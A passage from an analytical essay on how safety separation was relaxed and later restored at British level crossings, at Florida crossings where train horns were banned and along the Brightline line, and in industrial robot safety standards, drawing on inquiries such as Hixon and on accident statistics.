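| September 1963 | In rural areas, up to 150 vehicles an hour each way; in built-up areas, no limit if traffic could clear the crossing | No speed limit as such | 15 in 1964, 56 in 1965 |
| July 1966 | No limit anywhere if traffic could clear the crossing | No speed limit as such | 124 in 1966, 205 in 1967 |

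From 1963, trains could go at any speed as long as the slowest took no more than 40 seconds longer than the fastest to reach the crossing after the warning began.

The 1962 revision followed McMullen's visit to the United States and Canada, where he judged the automatic crossings "undoubtedly safe" and suggested relaxing some British requirements. The revision did relax some, but it also added protection against equipment failure. In 1963 McMullen became Chief Inspecting Officer and sent another working party, under Colonel W. P. Reed, to France and Holland. By then, the French had more than 1,300 automatic crossings but had not seriously considered them for busy town roads. Britain largely followed the Dutch, who had more than 200, many at busy sites, and thought they would work almost anywhere.

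The recorded reason for the later revisions was that the existing limits were too restrictive, meaning too few crossings qualified. Officials had little British evidence that looser limits would be safe. In 1957 the railways' chief signal engineer had promised the Commons committee that they would begin with a limited number of crossings, to make sure of their ground. The first, at Spath in Staffordshire, did not open until February 1961. By September 1963 there were at most six, with a combined total of no more than about 16 years of operation.

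There had been no collisions with trains in that time. By the same arithmetic as for the worker's shortcut, 16 crossing-years without a collision rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one accident every five years at each crossing. Manned crossings had about one death every 340 crossing-years. Even decades without a collision in a trial of that size would not have shown that the new crossings were as safe as the old ones.

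### Twenty-four seconds

The crossing at Hixon shows how the barriers worked. A train passing over a switch 1,000 yards away started the warning. Red lights flashed and bells rang for eight seconds, the barriers came down over the next eight, and about eight seconds later the fastest permitted train, at 85 mph, reached the road. This gave road users about 24 seconds of warning.

A train driver needed much more notice than that. Britain's older signals worked in pairs, with a distant signal warning the driver what to expect at the stop signal ahead. At 85 mph, the driver needed about 15 seconds to see the distant signal properly, and the train would cover its braking distance in 36 seconds at full speed. That made about 51 seconds' warning before the stop signal, which usually stood 250 yards short of the crossing. By the time the road lights started flashing, the train had already passed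 any signal that could have stopped it before the crossing.

Moving the trigger point further out would have allowed signals to protect the crossing, but the road would have been closed for much longer, especially for slow trains, which take longer to cover the distance from the trigger point. The inquiry calculated that the existing barriers closed the road for 35 seconds for a train at 85 mph and 101 seconds for one at 30 mph. With signals and a device to check that the crossing was clear, those times would rise to 84 and 237 seconds. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, gives a larger increase, from about 30 seconds to between three and five minutes.

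Short closures were the main benefit for drivers. The Ministry used traffic counts from four crossings to calculate that automatic barriers would cut the hours vehicles spent waiting by at least 90%. At Hensall in Yorkshire, the total would fall from 78 vehicle-hours a day to about four. Signal protection would have eliminated most of that saving.

There was also a safety argument for a short warning. A half-barrier leaves the other half of the road open, so an impatient driver can weave round it. The railways' engineer told the Commons committee in 1957 that if a train always came soon after the barriers fell, people would quickly learn that they could not beat it. A longer wait would tempt them to try. The Ministry still held this view in 1968, when it wrote that the train's "formidable onset" reinforced the signals.

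The argument is plausible, and some later evidence supports it. In 2013 a motorist died while weaving round the barriers at Athelney after they had been down for a long time, according to Rail Engineer. But the short warning did not stop drivers from weaving, which had caused five of the eight collisions at British automatic crossings by the time of the inquiry. Nobody knew how many more there would have been with a longer warning. Gibbens, who led the inquiry, thought that officials' concern with these drivers amounted "almost to an obsession" and that law-abiding drivers should come first.

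Officials had based the timing on a car approaching at 60 mph. They worked out how much warning its driver would need to stop, added time for the barriers to fall and then kept the final interval as short as they could. They reckoned this suited the 95% of road traffic that moved at more than 20 mph. They did not work out how long the longest and slowest vehicle would need to clear the crossing if it was already there when the lights began to flash. Gibbens thought this calculation would probably have revealed the danger at the outset.

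### The transporter at Hixon

The Hixon crossing became automatic in April 1967, and British Railways withdrew its attendant in July. The site looked ideal, on a straight road in flat country with good visibility. A later count found about 870 road vehicles and 26 trains a day. The road traffic was within the original 1958 limit, but the trains were 25 mph too fast.

On 6 January 1968 a road transporter was taking a 120-ton transformer from the English Electric works at Stafford to a depot just beyond the crossing. The transporter was 148 feet long, with a tractor at each end, and weighed 162 tons. Two police constables in a patrol car led it. The front driver, Brindley Groves, saw from a road sign that the crossing was automatic, but he had never used one. He assumed that if his load was on the line, some mechanism would stop the train in time.

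The load stood three inches higher than the clearance posted for the electric wires above the railway. Groves could have lowered it before the crossing, but he slowed from about four miles an hour to two so that his crew could judge the gap by eye.

The near barrier was 30 feet from the far rail, so the whole transporter had to travel 178 feet to get clear. At its speed of two miles an hour, this would take about a minute. To clear the crossing in 24 seconds, it needed to travel at just over five miles an hour based on these distances, though the inquiry put the minimum at six.

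Most of the transporter was across the tracks when the Manchester to London express set off the warning. The equipment worked correctly, and one of the barriers came down on top of the transformer. Groves saw the train and accelerated. Alan Illsley, who was driving the rear tractor, also accelerated, deliberately moving into the train's path. Because both men sped up, the train hit only the last seven or eight feet of the transformer, but it was still travelling at about 75 mph. Three railwaymen and eight passengers died, and 45 people were injured.

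A telephone on the barrier post connected to the signal box, and a sign told drivers with exceptional or heavy loads to ring the signalman before crossing. The telephone was the replacement safeguard for any vehicle too slow to cross in the 24 seconds, and a call would have prevented the accident. Nobody in the transporter crew or the police car noticed the sign, which stood seven feet from the kerb at an angle to the road. The sign also told people to ring in an emergency, and Ministry engineers had deliberately made those words more prominent, so a quick reading suggested that the telephone was only for people already in trouble.

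The sign's position may not have mattered much, because Gibbens doubted that Groves would have obeyed it. Hardly anyone else had used the telephone for its main purpose, which was to call about heavy loads. The signalmen at the two boxes nearest Hixon knew of no such calls, although a month earlier another driver from the same firm had asked his police escort to make one. At Leominster, where heavy industrial traffic used an automatic crossing, no such calls came in even after the accident. British Railways had never checked how often people used the telephones, and 18 automatic crossings still didn't have one.

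### The warnings before the accident

Fourteen months earlier, in November 1966, the haulier, Robert Wynn and Sons, had nearly lost a lorry at the Leominster crossing. The lorry, which was carrying a crane, grounded on the railway with an express approaching, and the driver, James Horton, got it clear just as the train passed behind it. Commercial Motor's *Hixon crash report* (1968), written for the road haulage trade, picked out this near-miss as one of the key points in the inquiry's findings.

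Wynn's wrote to British Railways to point out that the train came within seconds and could not be stopped. A senior manager replied that the chance of a vehicle stalling on a crossing had been considered and found too remote, and that "the hazard was of your firm's making". He did not mention the telephone. Gibbens criticised the reply's arrogance, and thought that explaining the telephone procedure would in all probability have prevented the Hixon accident.

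The tone of the letter annoyed the firm's directors, and they let the matter drop. They gave their drivers no warning, even about stalling. They knew that their largest vehicles went over level crossings at walking pace and would take about a minute, but they did not connect this with the timing in their own letter. Gibbens judged their failure to be the main factor contributing to the disaster.

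British Railways had known since early 1964 that some vehicles could not clear an automatic crossing in time. Under its old rule book, stationmasters were supposed to ask local users of traction engines to give warning before they crossed. For the automatic crossings, it relied on the telephone and the posted notice. It printed 1,000 leaflets about Hixon and gave talks in the local schools, but sent nothing to Wynn's or Pickfords, the country's two largest heavy hauliers.

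At the Ministry, the Railway Inspectorate knew how quickly trains reached automatic crossings, while the bridges division, which approved routes for exceptionally heavy loads, knew how slowly those loads moved. In 1966 the bridges division decided not to mention automatic crossings on those routes because drivers could see them for themselves. But drivers couldn't tell by looking that a train could arrive 24 seconds after the warning began. The Ministry then approved the route to Hixon without mentioning the crossing.

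Officials had also sent the police the Requirements, a technical document labelled as a guide for the railways, which mentioned the telephone on its sixth page. The Chief Constable of Staffordshire read only the covering letter and a short explanatory note, which did not mention the telephone. The Ministry's publicity was meant to calm people's fears and "create a climate of acceptance" for crossings that did not look safe. This was an odd way to introduce a system that depended on road users protecting themselves, since they needed to know above all that the train could not stop.

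These failures resemble the scattered decisions that Rasmussen traced in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case, but pressure to save time or money does not explain them all. Nobody seems to have decided against warning hauliers because of the cost. But pressure to save money had led to the removal of the keeper, who might have seen the transporter coming and could have asked for the trains to be held, so a simple oversight was enough to cause a disaster.

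The danger existed before the relaxations of 1962 to 1966. A transporter moving at two miles an hour would also have been trapped at Spath in 1961. The relaxations multiplied the places where this could happen and allowed automatic crossings on lines with fast expresses, before anybody had noticed the problem.

### The verdict and the figures behind it

Gibbens and his two technical advisers concluded that automatic half-barriers were reasonably safe and that Britain should keep them, with further safeguards. They wanted at least 32 seconds' warning instead of 24, and more time between trains when a second one was coming. Drivers of vehicles that could not cross at 10 miles an hour would have to telephone first. The Ministry had made this a condition for special loads straight after the accident, as the Minister confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1968). The equipment changes took longer and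 later made new crossings considerably more expensive.

The accident figures only weakly supported the verdict. In the seven European countries that the inquiry compared, including Britain, an average of 23 people a year died at about 3,300 automatic crossings between 1964 and 1967. That is about 0.7 deaths a year per 100 crossings, more than twice the rate at British manned crossings. Some of the foreign crossings were extremely busy, which could easily explain the difference. Colin Buchanan, a professor of transport who gave evidence, pointed out that nobody had related accidents to the number of people crossing. He thought that doing so might show that manned crossings with linked signals had "got the edge" on safety.

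The British figures also depended heavily on the cut-off date. By the end of 1967, one person had been killed at automatic crossings. By the end of April 1968, after the accidents at Hixon and Beckingham, at least 16 had been killed in fewer than 480 crossing-years, more than 10 times the rate at manned crossings. Two accidents are a poor basis for a rate, and the inquiry was held only because one of them had happened. But if two accidents could change the figures this much, the earlier record could not have shown that the crossings were safe.

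The equipment had also failed more often than the accidents suggest. Between 1964 and 1967 there were 19 recorded failures in which road users might get no warning of a train, or roughly one per crossing every 20 years. Seven happened because rusty rails conducted electricity too poorly for the system to detect the train. Some crossings also measured a train's speed and delayed the warning for slow ones. During the hearings, British Railways disclosed that a locomotive without carriages could accelerate faster than the designers had assumed. The Ministry's witness, who had not known this, recognised that such a locomotive might arrive before the barriers were down.

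One of the two advisers, Granville Berry, wanted a more cautious policy. He thought the Ministry should develop devices that could detect a vehicle on the line and hold the train at a signal, and adopt them once they worked. Until then, he wanted it to convert only those manned crossings whose gates had no link to the signals. This would have let British Railways save on wages without removing any signal protection. Of the 207 automatic crossings in use by early 1968, only 54 had replaced gates of that kind, and conversion had removed signal protection at the other 153.

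Gibbens and the other adviser disagreed. Full protection would have raised the price of a crossing from at least £7,850 to about £30,000 and brought back most of the delays, so British Railways would probably have stopped converting crossings. Gibbens estimated that the emergency telephone could protect a stalled vehicle until about three or four minutes before a fast train arrived, and he thought a breakdown after that was too unlikely to justify the expense. He recommended converting the manned crossings faster, one area at a time, so that the public would get used to the barriers.

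## Did accidents bring separation back at railway crossings?

The changes that Gibbens recommended after Hixon made half-barriers safer but much more expensive. Before the accident, British Railways paid an average of £8,600 to install an automatic half-barrier crossing. It expected to pay at least £13,000 for one that met the new standard, according to Hansard (1969), the official record of Parliament. By November 1971, 203 of these crossings were in use, slightly fewer than in early 1968. Hansard (1971) shows that the government had authorised only two more and was considering applications for another five. The government did not issue new technical requirements until 1971, which may explain some of this lull, but the high price was still frustrating the railways in the mid-1970s.

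The railways could still save the keepers' wages if somebody found a cheaper crossing. In 1976 the Department of Transport and British Rail (formerly British Railways) set up a joint working party to look for one, and it reported in 1978. According to the Department of Transport's *Report on level crossing protection*, the working party's first task was to make half-barriers cheaper without harming "their present excellent safety record". Its second was to consider whether Britain could safely use crossings without barriers on minor roads, as some other European countries did.

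### Lights without a barrier

Since 1963, Britain had used automatic open crossings, which have warning lights but no barrier, on quiet lines with slow trains. At these crossings, which engineers call locally monitored, the train driver had to approach slowly enough to stop if the lights had failed or something was on the crossing, so somebody still checked the road before the train reached it.

The working party recommended raising the top speed at these crossings from 35 to 55 mph, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Investigation into the safety of automatic open level crossings* (2011). A train at 55 mph has almost two and a half times the kinetic energy it has at 35. The working party also recommended a new type of crossing, which engineers call remotely monitored, for trains travelling at up to 75 mph. This was essentially a half-barrier crossing without the barriers.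 A signaller could see from an indicator whether the lights were working, but nobody checked that the road was clear.

Britain had 58 automatic open crossings in 1977, 122 in 1982 and about 250 in 1986, according to Hansard (1987). Their number was already growing before the working party reported, but the increase rose from about 13 a year between 1977 and 1982 to about 32 a year between 1982 and 1986.

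Leaving out the barriers reduced only the installation cost. Hansard's *Railway crossings*, a set of written answers from 1991, gives an average installation cost of £73,000 for an automatic open crossing and between £100,000 and £135,000 for one with barriers. Either an open crossing or a half-barrier cost about £12,000 a year to run. Nearly all of the wage saving came from removing the keeper, and a half-barrier would also have made that possible.

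There were still reasonable arguments for the open crossing. The first remotely monitored one opened in 1983 at Naas, on the line from Gloucester to Newport, and was probably an improvement. The crossing previously had only miniature red and green lights, and a fatal collision happened there in 1979, according to Railsigns, a reference website on British signalling. Some rural lines might have closed without cheap crossings. Lord Underhill, an opposition peer, told the House of Lords in 1986 that he understood that an unmanned crossing at Lockington, in Humberside, had been a condition of keeping the railway open.

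### Five days in July

On 21 July 1986 the MP Michael Clark asked the government to review these crossings after several recent accidents. The minister, David Mitchell, had no plans to do so. He replied that the equipment had been in full working order every time and that each accident had happened because a road user failed to follow "the simple rules" (Hansard, 1986). He added that an accident was about one and a third times as likely at a gated crossing as at a locally monitored open crossing.

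Five days later a passenger train from Bridlington to Hull hit a van on the open crossing at Lockington, and all four coaches derailed. Eight passengers and one person in the van died. The crossing was remotely monitored, so the minister's comparison did not include it.

Two days after the accident, the Earl of Caithness, a junior transport minister, told the House of Lords that there had been two other fatal accidents at this type of crossing in the previous two months, although Britain had only 42 such crossings (Hansard, 1986). The government had not held inquiries into those accidents because the cause of each was clear. Rasmussen criticised this habit. An inquiry might have examined why drivers kept passing the lights at these crossings.

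Caithness also told the Lords that automatic crossings were "generally much safer than manned crossings". When another peer asked whether accident levels at ungated or half-gated crossings differed from the average, Caithness did not know. By then, the chief railway inspector had decided not to recommend any more automatic open crossings until their safety record had been re-examined.

### Accidents per what?

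The government gave that job to Peter Stott, a professor of civil engineering at King's College London. In 1987 he concluded that, for a given amount of traffic, collisions were about 20 times as likely at locally monitored open crossings as at half-barriers. The rate at remotely monitored open crossings was probably as high or higher. He acknowledged that he had few accidents to work with, but thought the statistics were robust enough to support his conclusion.

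Stott's and the minister's findings could both have been right, although they seem to contradict each other. Stott and the minister compared different types of crossing and probably also calculated accident rates differently. Mitchell did not explain his method, but he most likely counted accidents per crossing, whereas Stott took account of the traffic moment (trains multiplied by road vehicles). The invented figures below show how much this difference in method can matter.

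| Type of crossing | Trains a day | Vehicles a day | Traffic moment | Accidents a year per 100 crossings | Accidents a year per million of traffic moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 40 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Half-barrier | 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Open | 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 3 | 10 |

In this example, a gated crossing is a third more likely to have an accident than an open one, as the minister said. But for the same traffic, the open crossing has 20 times the accident rate of the half-barrier, as Stott said. The open crossing compares well in the fifth column only because few trains and cars meet there.

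Stott's measure is much better for deciding what to build, because removing the gates from a crossing doesn't remove its traffic. If accidents rose in proportion to the traffic moment, replacing the gates in the example with an open crossing would increase accidents from 4 to 80 a year per 100 crossings. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the first car to stop on a busy road also holds back the cars behind it. Stott adjusted his traffic figures because accidents do not rise in proportion to road traffic.

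The number of deaths gave little support to the claim that automatic crossings were much safer than manned ones. Hansard's *Level crossings* lists 21 deaths at automatic open crossings from 1984 to 1988 and five at manned crossings of every kind, although manned crossings were far more numerous. Without the nine deaths at Lockington, the open crossings would still have had more than twice as many deaths as the manned ones. The minister's figure was for accidents, and may have included vehicles that hit the gates when no train was involved.

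### Barriers return slowly

Stott proposed that the predicted risk at each open crossing should be less than one death in 100 years, about the same as at a half-barrier. Crossings with more traffic would need slower trains to meet this limit. Of the 206 locally monitored crossings, 42 failed his test, as did 32 of the 44 remotely monitored ones. He wanted better protection at all the crossings that failed within five years.

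He asked for half-barriers or slower trains and did not ask British Rail to bring back the keeper or the link to the signals, so even full compliance would restore only part of the separation that the old gates had provided. British Rail eventually converted all but one of the remotely monitored crossings, mainly to half-barriers. It also introduced a cheaper design, essentially a locally monitored open crossing with half-barriers added. The first of these opened at Beccles in Suffolk in 1988.

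The work took longer than five years. In 1991 a minister reported that British Rail had fitted barriers at 44 of the 126 crossings in the programme, which covered considerably more crossings than the 74 that had failed the test. Four crossings still did not meet Stott's criteria in March 1995, according to Hansard (1995), and one of those had no conversion date.

Deaths fell considerably, but not by as much as planned. Stott's changes were supposed to reduce them from as many as three a year to fewer than four in ten years. Between 2000 and 2009, seven people in road vehicles died in collisions at locally monitored open crossings. Stronger cars probably contributed to the improvement.

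Most of the crossings that had passed Stott's test stayed open. There were 137 locally monitored ones in 2000 and 114 in 2010. The table shows the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's counts of collisions between trains and road vehicles over the ten years to 2009, alongside the number of crossings at the end of that period.

| Type of crossing | Crossings, end of 2009 | Collisions, 2000–2009 | Collisions per 100 crossings |
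|---|---|---|---|
| Open, locally monitored | 115 | 53 | 46 |
| Half-barrier | 453 | 39 | 9 |
| Locally monitored with half-barriers | 52 | 3 | 6 |
| Manned gates or barriers, including those watched by camera | 808 | 4 | 0.5 |

By this time open crossings were worst on the minister's measure too, and they were worse than half-barriers for a given amount of traffic. The first and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of the barrier, because the two types of crossing otherwise work in much the same way. The crossings without barriers had about eight times as many collisions each. British Rail had generally put barriers at the riskier sites, so the comparison may understate how much barriers help.

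### A barrier cheap enough to fit

In September 2009, a fatal collision occurred at an open crossing at Halkirk, in the far north of Scotland, where trains could cross at 50 mph. Halkirk was one of five crossings where the permitted train speed still exceeded limits based on Stott's work, more than 20 years after he proposed them. Network Rail was already working on safety improvements at open crossings when the accident happened, and later reduced the limit at Halkirk to 35 mph.

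Investigators concluded that the lack of a barrier was the main reason drivers passed the red lights at open crossings, whether deliberately or by mistake. In 1986 the minister had treated much the same behaviour as a reason not to review the crossings.

Network Rail had been slow to add barriers because it could not easily justify the cost. The industry's risk model estimated that vehicle collisions at all 115 locally monitored open crossings caused 0.3 deaths and weighted injuries a year, the equivalent of about one death every 380 years at each crossing. A barrier that prevented every collision for 30 years would therefore save, on average, less than a tenth of a life. A cheap addition to an old crossing is much easier to justify on those figures than a new crossing.

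Network Rail developed a way to fit half-barriers to the existing equipment and first used it at Ardrossan Harbour, in western Scotland, in April 2012. Investigators had singled out the Princes Street crossing in the same town as unusually busy for an open crossing, and it got full barriers in 2018. A laser scanner there checks that no pedestrian is on the crossing before the exit barriers come down.

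Fuller separation also came back, but mostly because new technology had made it cheaper. From 1971, a signaller several miles away could use cameras to check that a crossing with full barriers was clear before letting a train through. Britain had 390 of these crossings by the end of 2010. In 2009 and 2010, engineers at Filey, in Yorkshire, tested a radar detector that replaced the signaller's check and prevented trains from getting a clear signal while something was on the crossing. Berry, the dissenting adviser at the Hixon inquiry, had asked for such a device in 1968.

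Closing a crossing removes the danger, but Network Rail has found it much easier to close paths and farm tracks than roads. Its total fell from 6,592 crossings to 6,279 during 2010. Nearly all the reduction was in footpath crossings and crossings where users open the gates themselves, while the number of half-barriers stayed at 453. Network Rail was trying to close only ten open crossings at the time.

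### Silent trains in Florida

British officials often changed the equipment, train speeds and choice of sites together, so it is hard to tell how much any one safeguard contributed. Florida came closer to a controlled experiment because local governments removed a single warning at night and kept it during the day.

From July 1984, a Florida law allowed counties and cities to ban train horns between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at crossings that had gates, lights and bells. The pressure came from residents who wanted to sleep rather than from cost. The law applied only to railways operating entirely within the state, which in practice meant the Florida East Coast Railway. By the end of 1989, the bans covered 511 of its 600 gated crossings.

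The Federal Railroad Administration's *Florida's Train Whistle Ban* (1995) compares equal periods before and during the bans. Nighttime collisions rose from 39 to 115. During the day, when trains still sounded their horns at the same crossings, collisions went from 110 to 109. Faulty gates or careless local drivers should have raised daytime collisions too.

In August 1990, federal officials sent an early version of these results to every local government with a ban. None repealed its ban, and the number of affected crossings rose to 537. In July 1991, the Federal Railroad Administration overruled them with its *Emergency Order Requiring Use of Train Borne Audible Warning Devices*. Nighttime collisions fell from 51 in the two years before the order to 16 in the two years after it, according to the agency's *Nationwide Study of Train Whistle Bans* (1995). Daytime collisions fell only from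 34 to 31.

The horn clearly mattered, but the size of its effect is less certain and may be smaller than the first figures from Florida suggested. Collisions at night had almost tripled, but they had risen by an average of 54.5% at comparable crossings without bans. After allowing for this, the regulator estimated that silencing the horn increased collisions by about 91%, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Excess Risk Estimate for Highway-Rail Grade Crossings* (2009). Florida's transport department objected that the regulator had measured accidents by time rather than by the number of trains. On the department's own measure, accidents at the affected crossings still rose from one per 289,000 warning activations to one per 96,000. At 831 crossings in other states, the accident rate fell by 38% when the bans ended.

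The order lasted until November 2009, when new rules allowed Florida's communities to silence the horns again under certain conditions. They could do so by adding gates that close the whole road or raised dividers that stop drivers from swerving around a half-gate. A community has to calculate the resulting risk and show that it is either no higher than it would be with horns or below a national threshold. A community that relies on the threshold can therefore silence the horns without fully replacing the protection they gave, so its local risk can rise. By September 2024, the United States had 5,469 crossings in these "quiet zones", according to Duhon (2025).

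### Brightline

In 2018 the private company Brightline began running fast passenger trains along the Florida East Coast line. By then, according to WLRN's *Killer Train* (2025), local governments had again banned horns on parts of the line, and several had resisted closing dangerous crossings. American rules require railways to remove road crossings where trains exceed 125 mph. Brightline stays below that limit, so it can run at street level for most of the route. Its trains travel at up to 79 mph between Miami and West Palm Beach and up to 110 mph further north.

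Wallman, Leibowitz and colleagues, in *Killer Train*, counted 182 people killed by Brightline trains between 2017 and July 2025. That was about 24 deaths per million train miles, compared with 13 for the slower freight trains on the same line. Nobody had died on the final stretch to Orlando, which is fenced and has no crossings, but that stretch opened only in 2023.

Better crossing gates could have prevented only some of these deaths. Only 24 of the dead were in vehicles, and about 60% of the victims were hit away from crossings. Many people cut across the open tracks because the nearest crossing was a long walk away. Because so many deaths happened away from crossings, we can't tell from the total how much the horn bans contributed. Deaths rose sharply in parts of South Florida where trains don't sound their horns, but those areas are also densely populated, and nobody has made a comparison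 as careful as the one from the 1980s.

Brightline blames the deaths on illegal and often reckless behaviour, and says more than half were confirmed or suspected suicides. Medical examiners had ruled 75 of the 182 deaths (41%) suicides. Even if every victim had broken a rule, a fence might still have kept some of them off the track.

Frank Frey, a federal railway engineer, walked the route in 2014 and reported that trespassing had reached "epidemic" proportions. He wanted fences to direct people to the crossings, and more gate arms and road dividers on the faster section. Brightline resisted, but the state later required the upgrades on the 110 mph section. Most deaths, however, have happened further south, where the upgrades are less common. About 100 of the line's 331 crossings still had only two gate arms in 2025, which drivers could swerve around.

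Brightline also opposed state bills that would have made it pay for fencing, which one of its officials called ineffective and expensive. It supported fencing once a federal grant became available in 2022. Under the grant, federal and state governments would pay $35 million for safety improvements and Brightline would pay $10 million. The money took 33 months to arrive, and 101 people died in that time.

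The Pulitzer Prize board credited the reporters' investigation with prompting the release of safety funding and new crossing standards (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Finalist*). In June 2026, Brightline said safety improvements had helped reduce incidents by 30% that year (FOX 35 Orlando, *Brightline reports decline in rail corridor incidents after safety upgrades*, 2026). This is the company's own figure and covers less than six months. By August, the death toll had passed 200 (BBC News Mundo, *Por qué más de 200 personas han muerto en las vías*, 2026).

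In January 2026, Florida legislators introduced bills that would have required equipment at crossings to warn train crews immediately of a person, animal or car in the way. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that by February, amendments had reduced the requirement to a study of the technology.

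## How did industrial robots come out from behind fences?

Factories had a better technical case than railways for removing barriers. A train driver who sees somebody on the track usually can't stop in time, but a robot arm can stop in well under a second, so a sensor that detects a person can prevent a collision. Factories still began by adding barriers, after several workers had died within reach of early robots.

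### Deaths within the robot's reach

Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where carts with mechanical arms moved parts in and out of tall storage racks. In January 1979 he entered the third level of the racks to investigate a malfunction, according to appeal judge Sullivan, and a machine struck and killed him. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that his family claimed the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

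A jury awarded $10 million against the manufacturer, Litton, which settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. Litton argued that Ford had agreed to keep employees out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989) explains why the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim. If Litton was right about the agreement, Williams's safety depended on someone enforcing a rule when the equipment had malfunctioned.

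In July 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Akashi, Japan, went to check a faulty robot. Opening the safety barrier would have cut the power, but he jumped over it and apparently started the robot by accident. It pinned him against another machine, and his colleagues didn't know how to stop it. The plant then put man-high fences around its other two robots.

The first robot death that American investigators studied in detail happened in July 1984, at a firm that made die-cast metal parts. The robot had a safety rail with an interlocked gate, but the rail left gaps of 32 and 19 inches, according to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*. A 34-year-old operator got inside, probably to clear scrap metal with an air hose, and the back of the robot trapped him against a steel post. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague found him only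 after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) compares the death of an American robot operator with four deaths in Japan. All five victims were experienced, had gone in to deal with a problem and had bypassed some safety measure. The paper suggests that the American operator's own behaviour may have been the main cause of his death. He had finished a training course three weeks earlier and colleagues had warned him, but they had also seen him in the robot's work area before while it was running. The company was working six or seven days a week, and clearing scrap without stopping the robot would have saved time. After his death, the company installed a fence that closed the gaps, which it could have done earlier.

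### The rules that put up the fences

NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) recommended barriers with interlocked gates, backed up by sensors, and told employers that operators should never be within reach of a working robot. *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987), from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), described a proper barrier as one that nobody could get through, over, under or around. OSHA accepted a low rail or a chain only if the hazard was minimal and a proper barrier was not feasible. It also accepted pressure mats and light curtains, but it did not recommend the newer proximity detectors, which were still being tested for reliability, unless a specific analysis supported their use.

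Japan added a section on industrial robots to its safety ordinance in 1983. The ordinance requires employers to take measures such as fencing wherever contact with a robot rated above 80 watts could endanger a worker.

A fence protects people well while the robot is working and they are outside, but people have to go inside to program the robot, free jams and make repairs, often with the power on. Sanderson and colleagues cited 36 robot accidents in Sweden, of which 14 happened during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setting up. The American standard recommended a top speed of 250 millimetres a second during programming, so workers shared space with slow robots long before anyone sold collaborative robots. By 1984, some European countries were even using less guarding to avoid giving workers a false sense of security.

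Robot makers had a part in these rules from the start. Their trade association, now called the Association for Advancing Automation, produced the American standard, R15.06. Its president told EHS Today that R15.06 was the first industrial robot safety standard. Such standards are not OSHA regulations, but OSHA told its inspectors in 1987 that they could use R15.06 to evaluate robot safety.

### A robot without a cage

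In December 2008 the Danish plastics and rubber supplier Linatex bought a robot arm to load its machine tools and installed it beside its employees without a fence. The manufacturer, Universal Robots, calls this the first sale of an industrial robot able to work safely alongside people. Linatex's staff programmed the arm themselves on a touch screen.

In Universal Robots' *Collaborative robots ISO Technical Specification*, the company's founder, Esben Østergaard, argued that enclosures for conventional robots cost too much, took up too much space and made production less flexible. He gave no figures, but the space is easy to estimate. Suppose an arm whose base would fit on a dinner plate reaches 0.85 metres in every direction, and the fence stands half a metre beyond that so the arm can't crush anyone against it. The enclosure is then 2.7 metres square and covers about 7.3 square metres.

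Flexibility matters most to firms that make small batches. A car plant may weld the same body for years, so a fence costs little per car. A workshop that makes 300 of one part and then moves the robot to another machine has to move the fence too, or buy a second one.

### Four editions of the rules

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already begun to allow for people and robots working together, and its rules developed in four steps.

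| Rules | What they newly allowed | What they required | Were products on sale first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2006 | A person and a purpose-built robot working together in a defined space | Limits on speed, power or force | Universal Robots' first sale came two years later |
| ISO 10218:2011 | Limits on force and power set by a risk assessment of the particular job | At least one of four collaborative methods, with a visible sign that the robot was in collaborative operation | Yes, for more than two years |
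| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | Contact up to stated limits for each part of the body | A risk assessment covering the robot, its tool and the workplace | Yes, for seven years |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Little that was new, but shared work became part of the main standard | Robot classes, a test for maximum force, and cybersecurity measures | Yes, for 16 years |

ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006) still set cautious limits, which engineers usually summarised as a choice of three for the arm: a maximum speed of 250 millimetres a second, a maximum power of 80 watts, or a maximum force of 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram suitcase. It also defined the shared workspace as lying within the safeguarded space of the robot's cell. By 2016, ISO's definition required only that the workspace lie within the area where the robot operates.

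The 2011 edition dropped the fixed power and force limits, so the installer had to work out suitable ones for each job. Universal Robots thought this edition had concentrated on traditional robots and had not dealt with collaborative ones in detail. Its customers therefore worked beside its arms for several years before ISO published any figures for how hard an arm could safely hit them. The figures did not cover applications designed before they were published.

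The committee that wrote ISO's 2016 technical specification included Lasse Kieffer, Universal Robots' compliance officer. Manufacturers know how their machines fail, so a committee without them would probably have written worse rules, but they also had a direct interest in what the rules allowed. German accident insurers, who pay when a contact limit turns out to be too high, provided some balance by developing and testing limits of their own.

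Østergaard considered the new limits conservative. He compared them to the Victorian law that made somebody walk in front of each car with a red flag, and expected the limits to change as the research evolved and users became more comfortable with the technology. Better measurements of injury would be a good reason to relax a limit, but users' comfort is a poor one, since people can get used to a hazard that hasn't become smaller.

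The latest revision of ISO 10218 appeared only in 2025, although in May 2023 its participants had hoped to publish it by the end of that year (Contreras, 2023, *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards*). The new edition took in the content of the 2016 specification (ANSI, *ISO 10218-1:2025*). One of its developers told the safety magazine ISHN that they had also moved away from the term "collaborative robot" in favour of "collaborative application", since the same arm may be harmless when it moves foam blocks and dangerous when it holds a knife.

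### How Japan relaxed its fence rule

Japan allowed people to work beside robots without rewriting its ordinance. In July 2013, Kawasaki Robotics' *Kawasaki Robot e-News* told customers that it was unclear whether the ordinance permitted this for robots of more than 80 watts. A government reform office had proposed allowing it on the basis of a risk assessment or ISO's standards. Kawasaki hoped for quick approval to make production more efficient.

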